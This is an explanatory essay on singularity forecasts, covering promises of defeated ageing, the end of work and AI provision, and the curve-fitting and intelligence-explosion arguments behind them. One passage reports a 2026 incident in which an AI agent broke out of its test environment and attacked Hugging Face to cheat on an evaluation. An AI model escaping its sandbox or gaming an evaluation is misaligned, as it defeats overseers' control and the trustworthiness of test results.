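# Singularity forecasts of human immortality, the end of work and AI that sustains humankind

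## What the forecasts predict and where they came from

The technological singularity is a predicted period of technological change so fast, usually because of artificial intelligence (AI), that life afterwards is radically different and hard to foresee. The idea goes back to conversations among mathematicians in the 1950s. Science-fiction writers took it up, popular books spread it in the 2000s, and since 2024 the heads of large AI companies have written about it as close or already under way.

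Predictions of the singularity usually include three promises: people will stop dying of old age, they will no longer need to work, and machines will provide for them. Forecasters tend to present these together, but each is a separate claim, and its exact wording matters.

### What each promise amounts to

Most of these forecasters expect something less than immortality. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that people will be able to live as long as they want, which he said differs subtly from living forever. Two decades later, in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he said more exactly that solving ageing means the risk of dying does not go up as a person gets older. If that risk stayed at 1 in 1,000 per year, roughly the figure for a young adult in a rich country, the average person would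 live about another 1,000 years, but accidents, infections and violence would kill half of any group within about 690. In his latest book, Kurzweil claims that the first person who will reach 1,000 may already be alive, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024).

The usual route to such lives is longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds at least one year to people's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. People past that point could still be ageing, and their risk of death would start to climb again if research stalled. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more careful here than Kurzweil. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he forecasts a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years and says escape velocity might follow, with "no guarantee this is biologically possible".

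"The end of work" is an even looser phrase. Some forecasters mean full automation, where machines can do every paid task better or more cheaply than people. This leaves open whether people would have an income or how they would spend their time. Amodei thinks people will keep their jobs for a while even after very capable AI arrives, because if AI does 90% of a job, the other 10% becomes more valuable and grows to fill the workers' time. In the long run, he expects AI to become so effective and cheap that this no longer holds. Even then, he expects people to keep attempting hard things that nobody pays them for.

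In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, predicts upheaval in work but not its end. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and new ones to replace them. Jobs in the far future would look fake to us, he suggests, as today's would to a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago, but they would feel important to the people doing them. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge went further in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until the true technological unemployment of older predictions arrived.

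The promise that machines will provide for humankind depends on the most conditions. Machines must produce enough, somebody must distribute what they produce, and whoever controls the machines (or the machines themselves, if nobody does) must remain willing to share. Altman addresses production by describing robots that mine, drive and run factories to build more robots, and he says the resulting abundance depends on good governance. Amodei is one of the few to say anything about distribution. He mentions a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and an economy in which AI systems give people resources according to what the systems judge worth rewarding. He regards all such schemes as guesses and warns that exploitative versions are possible.

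An older and stronger version of the promise holds that humanity needs AI to survive. The British mathematician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by stating that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Vinge saw the appeal of a machine that could satisfy every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over, but he doubted that anyone would get one. He argued that rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

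### AGI and superintelligence

Nearly all the forecasts depend on two levels of machine ability. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Writers differ on where one ends and the other begins. For instance, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses AGI for human-level intelligence "or beyond", so a superintelligence is also an AGI.

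Amodei finds the term AGI imprecise and laden with hype, and instead describes a threshold he calls "powerful AI". Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and carries out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. Its owners can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This threshold is well above AGI as defined here and arguably superintelligence. However, powerful AI has no body and can act on the physical world only through existing tools, robots and people, which matters greatly for any claim about work or medicine.

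Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than a human one "weakly superhuman" and doubted that speed alone would show what a really superior mind is like. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts a definition of intelligence as the power to achieve goals across many domains divided by the resources used. On that definition, an AI that matches a human expert at a hundred times the expense is less intelligent than the expert. It would also be too expensive to take the expert's job.

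### Three meanings of "singularity"

Both Kurzweil and Vinge trace the word "singularity" to John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Kurzweil saw in the remark his own theme of exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant percentage per period. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity, and thought that without them there would only be a glut of technical riches.

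The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the resulting muddle into three schools, and his division is still the most useful one.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" in the sense of *accelerating change*. In his view, technology feeds on itself, so progress follows smooth, steepening curves that a forecaster can use to estimate roughly when a given threshold will be reached. In 2005 he defined the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he defines it more narrowly as the event in which people merge with AI by connecting their brains to artificial neurons in the cloud.

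One meaning of "singularity" is the intelligence explosion, which Good described. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He had sketched the idea a few years earlier in *The Scientist Speculates* (Good 1962), where he imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical successor. His argument does not require progress to follow a smooth curve.

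Vinge used "singularity" to mean *the horizon*, a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". According to Yudkowsky, this is the original meaning. As a novelist, Vinge had noticed that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully kept running into a future they could not describe. Yudkowsky explains the reasoning with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict exactly where it would move would have to play chess at its level, and in the same way nobody can predict in detail what a mind much smarter than their own will do.

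In their mild forms these ideas support one another. Acceleration could produce minds smarter than ours, those minds could improve themselves, and the results would be hard to foresee. In their strong forms, as Yudkowsky pointed out, they conflict. A forecaster who extends today's trend in computing to 2099 claims to predict events beyond Vinge's horizon. He also assumes that smarter-than-human machines won't change the trend, but on Good's argument they would speed it up enormously.

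Hutter also defines the singularity in a strict mathematical sense, as an infinite change in some observable quantity in finite time, but notes that the laws of physics will probably rule this out. Kurzweil uses the word as a metaphor for the limits of present understanding and says that rates of change will stay finite.

In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that we are now in the singularity, and Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote the same on his social network X. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the occasion was a week in which an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with both men. He said the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI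 was able to shut it down.

Whether Altman and Musk are right depends almost entirely on what "singularity" means. They are early in the sense Kurzweil gave the word in 2024, since nobody has merged with AI. Good's sense would require evidence that AI is improving AI in a runaway fashion, and a break-out from a test environment is not evidence of that. Altman's own sense is much easier to satisfy. He wrote in 2025 that the singularity happens bit by bit, with each wonder soon becoming routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez remarks that, on that reading, people could take any new capability as another sign of its arrival.

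### Who forecast what, and for when

The forecast dates refer to different events, so the table gives the event with each date. It includes two forecasters who were not part of the line of argument so far. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated when computers would match the human brain. Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on ageing, made the case for escape velocity in the early 2000s.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Date |
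|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Before the end of the twentieth century, "more probable than not" |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level intelligence in supercomputers | By 2010 (in 1998 he moved human-level AI to 2040) |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| de Grey | 2004 | The first person to live to 1,000 | Might already be 60 years old |
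| Kurzweil | 2005, repeated in 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | Escape velocity for people diligent about their health | 2029 to 2035 |
| Kurzweil | 2005, repeated in 2024 | The Singularity, by 2024 defined as merger with AI | Around 2045 |
| Amodei | 2024 | "Powerful AI" | Possibly as early as 2026 |
| Amodei | 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | Within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI |
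| Altman | 2025 | Robots that do tasks in the real world | Possibly 2027 |
| Altman | 2025 | Abundant intelligence and energy | The 2030s |
| Altman and Musk | 2026 | The singularity | Already under way |

The date Good forecast has passed without the machine he predicted, and the period Vinge gave has four years left. Kurzweil commits to his forecasts more firmly than Vinge or Amodei. Vinge said only that he would be surprised to be wrong, and Amodei calls his essay a set of guesses that could easily be wrong. Kurzweil names specific years and keeps to them. When a Science Friday interviewer asked him in 2024 whether the singularity might come before 2045, he said he was sticking with his prediction.

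Kurzweil ties his 2029 forecast in some places to the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, and in others to human-level intelligence in general. An AI could plausibly pass the test and still fall short of human-level intelligence. His 2045 forecast rests on different reasoning. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument, traces the date largely to an extrapolation of computing hardware, combined with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society.

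### How the promises depend on one another

The argument that leads from present-day AI to all three promises usually has four steps.

1. Computing keeps getting cheaper and AI keeps improving at something like the recent pace.
2. The trend carries AI as far as AGI.
3. Research on AI is one of the tasks an AGI can do, so AI takes over the work of improving AI, and superintelligence follows.
4. Superintelligent systems, working through laboratories and robots, defeat ageing, take over paid work and produce enough for everybody.

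A chain of predictions like this is less likely to hold than it seems. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of holding, given the steps before it, the whole chain would have about a 41% chance. The last step also combines several separate claims about biology, robotics and politics, and multiplying those in would lower the figure further.

Some forecasters do not rely on the whole chain of reasoning. Vinge listed routes to superhuman intelligence besides stand-alone AI, including computer networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Amodei expects AI to improve AI but gives that step a modest role, because he thinks experiments, hardware and institutions will limit progress well before intelligence does. De Grey argued that medicine that repairs the damage of ageing could achieve escape velocity without superintelligence. Even Kurzweil's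 own schedule puts the defeat of ageing ten years or more before the Singularity, so the Singularity cannot be its cause.

The promises can therefore come true separately, and work could end first. Software that does an office job can spread as fast as companies install it, whereas a treatment for ageing has to wait for cells to grow, animals to live out their lives and people to go through trials. Amodei notes that long-term studies of human health can take decades. If work ended first, a generation might retire early, on whatever income society allowed it, and still die at about the age its parents did.

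AI could also extend human life without ending work. This could happen if it speeds up biology far more than anything else, perhaps because robots stay clumsy or expensive. Amodei expects people to keep an advantage in physical work for a significant time. In that scenario, healthy people of 110 would still be nursing, building and repairing for a wage, and pension systems that assume retirement in one's sixties would need rebuilding.

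Provision and automation can also occur without each other. A government could pay everyone a basic income while most adults still have jobs, or machines could do all the work while their owners keep the proceeds. Vinge, drawing on the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, raised the bleakest form of this second danger, that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer need citizens.

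Some writers count copying minds into computers as the surest kind of immortality, but it depends on a different set of conditions. Amodei thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle but places it outside the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI that his forecast covers. Hutter takes uploaded minds seriously as a path to the singularity, but he described the movement to extend human life indefinitely as only loosely related to the singularity community.

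## Extrapolating accelerating trends

The forecasts are based on the claim that progress has been speeding up for a very long time and will keep doing so. Forecasters support it by fitting curves to past data. Their predictions depend heavily on which curve they choose, because curves that look alike over a century of data can differ enormously a few decades later.

### The law of accelerating returns

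*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) makes the best-known case for extrapolating accelerating trends. It treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argues in four steps.

1. Each stage of a technology supplies the tools for the next. Engineers, for instance, use computers to design better computers.
2. Better tools make the work go faster, so the gains compound.
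3. As a technology becomes better value, people put more money into it, and the growth rate itself rises.
4. Any particular method eventually reaches its limits. Inventors then find another method, and growth continues.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy after adjusting for inflation. On the chart's logarithmic scale, exponential growth would make a straight line, but the points curve upwards. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

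The fourth step relies on the same chart. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of them. Kurzweil expected the law to fail by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

Kurzweil also claims, much more broadly, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He therefore expects the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (He gets this figure by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Continuous doubling gives about 14,800.) The claim is hard to test because nobody has a way to count years of progress, as they can count the calculations $1,000 buys.

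### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

Kurzweil's equations start by assuming that computing power per dollar is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and that this knowledge increases at a rate proportional to computing power. If A is the knowledge, then dA/dt = kA, where dA/dt is the speed at which A increases and k is a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth, which is too slow to match his chart. He therefore added spending on computers, which also grows exponentially, and got doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

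Kurzweil considered a stronger kind of feedback in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. If knowledge, A, grows at a rate proportional to A raised to any power above 1, it reaches infinity at a finite date, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and he thought a double exponential fitted the data better. He settled on a form close to dA/dt = kA log A. He justified it by arguing that each user of a network gains in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size, so the total value to all users grows as the size times its logarithm.

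A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose three quantities each start at 10 and grow by 2% a year at first.

| Years from start | Exponential (kA) | Doubly exponential (kA log A) | Hyperbolic (kA²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 17 | 20 |
| 40 | 22 | 26 | 50 |
| 49 | 27 | 34 | 500 |
| 50 | 27 | 35 | Infinite |
| 100 | 74 | 240 | None |
| 200 | 550 | 480,000 | None |

The doubling times explain the difference. The exponential quantity doubles every 35 years. The hyperbolic one takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, and infinitely many of these intervals add up to exactly 50 years. The doubly exponential quantity's doubling times also get shorter, but they shrink like the terms of the series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series has no limit, so the quantity becomes huge but remains finite.

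For the first 25 years, the three columns are close enough that patchy historical data could fit any of them. The date of infinity also depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, a set of notes on Moravec's version of the mathematics, points out that any power even slightly above 1 produces a singularity, but powers closer to 1 produce it later. In the example above, a power of 2 gives infinity in 50 years, a power of 1.1 in 500, and a power of 1.01 in 5,000.

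The philosopher Toby Ord has since derived Kurzweil's formula in another way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lets A stand for the number of AI researchers and assumes that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because researchers learn a little from one another. He thinks this is plausible but says the range of assumptions that gives the formula is narrow, since raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes A reach infinity in a finite time. Kurzweil's formula avoids that impossible result, but no measurement favors it over other formulas.

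Kurzweil's popular writing can blur the distinction. In a 2006 essay in *The Futurist*, which Tucker introduced in *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, Kurzweil wrote that the world would make 20 years of progress in 14 years and then the same again in seven. The historian Michael Bess objects in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that such growth is unsustainable in practice and that the reasoning, taken literally, becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil proposes a rate that doubles every decade, which gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The sum of these intervals has no limit, so progress would never become infinite.

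### The 1960 doomsday equation

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a famous hyperbolic forecast of world population in their *Science* article "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people differ because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate more effectively against nature, and so each person's contribution to growth might rise with numbers. They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained this formula for the population N in year t:

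N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula's typical error was about 7%. Because its exponent is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the final date. The .87 in that date corresponds to 13 November, but the margin of error was 5.5 years either way, and specifying a Friday was a joke.

For the middle of 2000, the formula raises 26.37 (2026.87 minus 2000.5) to the power 0.99, which gives 25.5. Dividing 179 billion by 25.5 gives 7.0 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other years and compares the results with United Nations estimates.

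| Middle of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | About 480 | 8.3 |

For three decades the formula's predictions of world population were too low. In 1987 Umpleby, who had long followed the equation, published an update in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern notes that the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). Actual population fell below the predictions in about 1993, and the gap then widened very fast.

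The formula failed because birth rates fell. It implied population growth of about 3.8% a year in 2000 and 15% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020. *End of the world in 2026?*, which tests the formula against later data, attributes the failure to the lack of any term for finite resources. That explanation fits the timing poorly, because growth slowed while people were getting richer and better fed. Parents in most of the world chose smaller families as living standards rose.

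Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that stabilising the population would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reported when the date arrived.

A curve that closely fit 2,000 years of data thus failed to predict a change only a few years away. The data did not determine the date of doomsday either, since *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with doomsday in about 2100 and a slightly different power also fits reasonably well.

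### Roodman's model of the world economy

Population stopped following the curve, but economic output might still follow it. David Roodman, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tested this in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), using estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His main series starts at $1.6 billion (in 1990 dollars) in 10,000 BCE, based on 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019.

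His basic equation makes the growth rate proportional to output raised to a power, which he estimates at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. This means each doubling of output has tended to raise the growth rate by about 46%. He added random shocks to allow for events such as plagues and wars, hoping they would make infinite output only one possible outcome. But starting from 2019, the model still puts the chance that no explosion ever comes at about 1 in 10^69. Its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

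Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), he takes this projection as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. He also thinks economists should have to justify assuming constant growth, rather than accelerating growth. In standard theory, people, machines and ideas all produce output, and societies reinvest some of the output in all three. Since everyone can use the same idea at once, doubling all three more than doubles output, and growth speeds up. To get constant growth, economists have to assume it from outside the model.

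Recent growth, however, has been slower than Roodman's model implies. A hyperbola with his exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Roodman also refitted the model to the data before each date and compared the next figure with its prediction. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were far higher than predicted, and the four since 1990 were low.

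The early data also contain less independent information than the 12,000-year span suggests. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so output estimates are largely population estimates multiplied by a constant. Much of the output curve therefore repeats the 1960 population curve. Roodman quotes the people who compiled the population figures, who defended their work but admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

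*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague at Open Philanthropy, offers an explanation for the slowdown. New ideas get harder to find, so constant growth requires an exponentially growing number of people looking for them. Growth could accelerate in the past because more output fed more people, who had more ideas. If that is right, it explains why growth hasn't accelerated since about 1880. It also means that the fall in birth rates that made the 1960 forecast fail weakens Roodman's too, because extra output now mostly raises living standards rather than population.

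This is why hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) puts it. The hypothesis is that AI researchers could multiply as fast as companies could pay to run them.

### Choosing the milestones in hindsight

Kurzweil's 2005 book supports the broader claim about progress with a different kind of chart. It plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, showing how long ago each one happened and how much time passed before the next. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line, with the time between milestones shrinking towards the present.

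Critics reply that the line may come from the way people remember history. Someone who lists about as many events from the past 100 years as from the 900 years before that, and as many again from the 9,000 years before that, will get the same line whatever happened. The gaps between events will seem to shrink to nothing at whatever date the person makes the list, so a scholar who did this in 1800 would have found history converging on 1800.

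Kurzweil answered by combining 15 lists from different sources, including encyclopaedias and museums, and showing that they agreed. This rules out the idea that he picked events to suit himself. It is a weaker answer to the main objection, because all the compilers looked back from roughly the same time and shared that period's sense of what was important. Theodore Modis, a physicist whose list Kurzweil used, argued that an S-curve also fits the milestones, with change fastest near the present and slowing afterwards.

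This criticism mostly does not apply to the computing chart, because a machine's speed and price do not depend on anyone's view of its importance. It mostly does not apply to population and output either.

### S-curves and the present trend in computing

Growth that feeds on itself usually meets a limit, and its full path then follows a stretched S. This makes forecasting difficult because the lower part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. Suppose a quantity starts at 10 and has a ceiling of 10,000. When an exponential with the same initial growth rate reaches 100, the S-curve is at 99. When the exponential reaches 1,000, the S-curve is at 910, a difference that ordinary errors in the data could hide. When the exponential reaches 10,000, the S-curve is at about 5,000 and flattening.

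Ord makes the same point about hyperbolas, but adds that a formula can still be useful if it holds only part of the way. A curve that eventually flattens might first multiply AI's abilities many thousands of times.

Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve. He claims that a new curve begins as the old one flattens, so the joined curves keep rising, and he does not expect the physical limits of matter and energy to constrain growth this century. His evidence is four changes of technology within a single field, which he chose because its growth had lasted. The speed of passenger aircraft also rose for decades, but no new technology took over when jets neared the speed of sound, except in a few supersonic airliners that were too costly to keep flying.

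Kurzweil's fitted formula for computing power gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025 and 10^17 in 2026, with a doubling time of under 11 months. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card released in January 2025 at $1,999, performs about 105 trillion standard calculations per second. After adjusting for inflation since 2001, that is roughly 10^14 per $1,000, or about 1/500 of the 2025 projection. Kurzweil's projection assumes the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use, but even by Nvidia's most favorable figure for such arithmetic, the card reaches only about 1/17 of the projected level.

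The growth rate is the larger problem for Kurzweil. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the performance of AI chips per dollar was rising by about 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. That is slower than the pace Kurzweil found for 1950 to 1966. If that rate held through 2026, the shortfall on the generous count would have grown from 17-fold to nearly 30-fold. Computing per dollar is still growing exponentially, but its growth rate has fallen, whereas his doubly exponential curve requires it to rise.

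Kurzweil usually defends his forecasts by saying that an error of a factor of ten or a hundred moves his dates by only a few years. That is true if computing power doubles every year, but at one doubling every 2.6 years, a 17-fold shortfall takes about 11 years to make up and a 500-fold shortfall about 24. Meanwhile, AI companies have greatly increased their computing power, mainly by buying many more chips. This fits the part of his argument about growing investment, but spending cannot grow faster than the economy for long.

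### Cheaper computing and better lives

Even a perfect forecast of computing would not show how much people gain from it. By Kurzweil's formula, computing per dollar rose about 250 trillion-fold over the twentieth century. Roodman notes that output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, a rate that produces a little more than a fivefold increase in a century. That increase reflects electricity, vaccines and many other advances as well as computers.

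*Expect exponential progress*, a 2008 opinion piece in the Christian Science Monitor, forecast that computing per dollar would grow another billionfold within 25 years and that this would unlock a solution to global warming. Such growth requires a doubling every ten months. A doubling every two and a half years would produce about a thousandfold gain over the same period. At either rate, more computing helps people design a better solar panel, but somebody still has to manufacture and install it.

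Kurzweil has two answers to this. First, he argues that exponential change is easy to miss in its early stages. The internet grew from 20,000 connected computers to 80,000 in two years during the 1980s and hardly anyone noticed, but the same fourfold growth from 20 million a decade later changed daily life. Second, he expects more and more fields to become information technologies and to speed up as they do. His best example is the Human Genome Project, which critics said would take thousands of years at the speed of the early equipment. It finished slightly ahead of its 15-year schedule.

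The genome example supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. Reading DNA means collecting information, which machines could do faster and faster. Cheaper computing has done much less to shorten the laboratory work and trials that a treatment still requires.

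## AI that improves AI

Good's 1965 argument concerns what happens when machines, rather than people, do the work of improving machines. Forecasters rely on it to predict that steady progress in computing will give way to a sudden break. The argument depends on how much each generation of AI improves the next, how long a generation takes, and how much of the research AI can do.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

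Good expected that a machine better than people at designing machines would build an even better one. He assumed this could happen repeatedly, and he gave no reason why each improvement should be large enough to matter.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that a critic can see exactly which step to deny:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
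2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which for Chalmers means AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

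Chalmers gives two arguments for expecting human-level AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. The philosopher John Searle has objected that a machine could copy human behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

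The step to smarter-than-human AI depends on an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer is not obviously extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers argued that machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Developers built the leading AI systems of 2026 with machine learning and have improved them in both ways.

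The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and people build an AI 10% more intelligent than themselves, that AI can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and after 49 such steps intelligence has grown about a hundredfold. If the gain instead halves at each step, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the human level.

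Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural objection. He answers that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. This is a single comparison, and Turing built on the mathematics of his day.

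Other critics doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only some ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming skill, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. This answers the objection but supports a narrower conclusion. Runaway progress in programming would help to defeat ageing only if it also advanced medical research. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for science than for happiness, and he leaves open how strong these links are.

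### Infinity in four years

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff quantified a related idea, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems as capable as people take over the research behind this. Once speed has doubled, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes only one year. The following doublings take six months, three months, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is therefore 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

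Hutter calls this the most compelling argument for a singularity. He notes that if the argument is valid, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, through a burst of acceleration rather than the slowdown most people expect.

The assumptions look least plausible near the end of the schedule. The twentieth doubling, which brings speed to about a million times its starting level, would take two minutes. In that time the AI researchers would have to design a new generation of chips, and factories would have to build and install it. Solomonoff's arithmetic assumes that each doubling requires only thinking, and always two years of it, whereas sustaining Moore's law has taken ever more labour and money.

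In the example, speed would not become infinite if part of each doubling always took the same time. Suppose each doubling takes 18 months of thinking, which speeds up, and six months of manufacturing, which does not. The thinking would never total more than three years, but the manufacturing would add six months every time. Ten doublings would then take about eight years, where people would have needed twenty. After that, speed would keep doubling about every six months.

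### Research labour against harder ideas

Economists allow for each doubling in the technology's quality to take more work than the last. They write the feedback as dA/dt = kA^r, where A measures how good the technology is and k is a constant. Growth is exponential if r = 1 and hyperbolic if r > 1.

The value of r comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation, the model is dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Jones assumed it was at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

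If the number of researchers stays fixed, β slows growth. But better AI effectively adds researchers. If A is the useful work AI does per unit of computation and C is the available computing power, the AI workforce is L = C × A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β). With computing power fixed, this is the simple equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. So r exceeds 1 when the speedup from extra researchers is greater than the slowdown from ideas becoming scarcer.

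The table shows what this means when the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Takes 15% longer | 7.6 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 3.8 years |
| 1.39 | Takes 24% less time | 1.5 years (infinite after 19 months) |

When r is below 1, progress continues, but the feedback alone cannot keep it from slowing. A thousandfold gain in under eight years would still be dramatic.

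The 1.39 comes from Li and colleagues' illustrative values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 is surprising, because it means doubling the workforce more than doubles its output. Li and colleagues also replaced smooth progress with improvements that arrive at random times. This randomness doesn't change the threshold, but it makes the date uncertain. Even an observer who knew every number in the model would stay just as unsure about the remaining time, relative to its length, as the date approached.

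Ord points out that A measures efficiency in this model, so the equation strictly describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Nobody has modelled that properly, partly because there is no agreed way to measure intelligence.

### Generation time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real AI improves in rounds. A company trains a model, people and AI agents do research with it, and their results go into the next model. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

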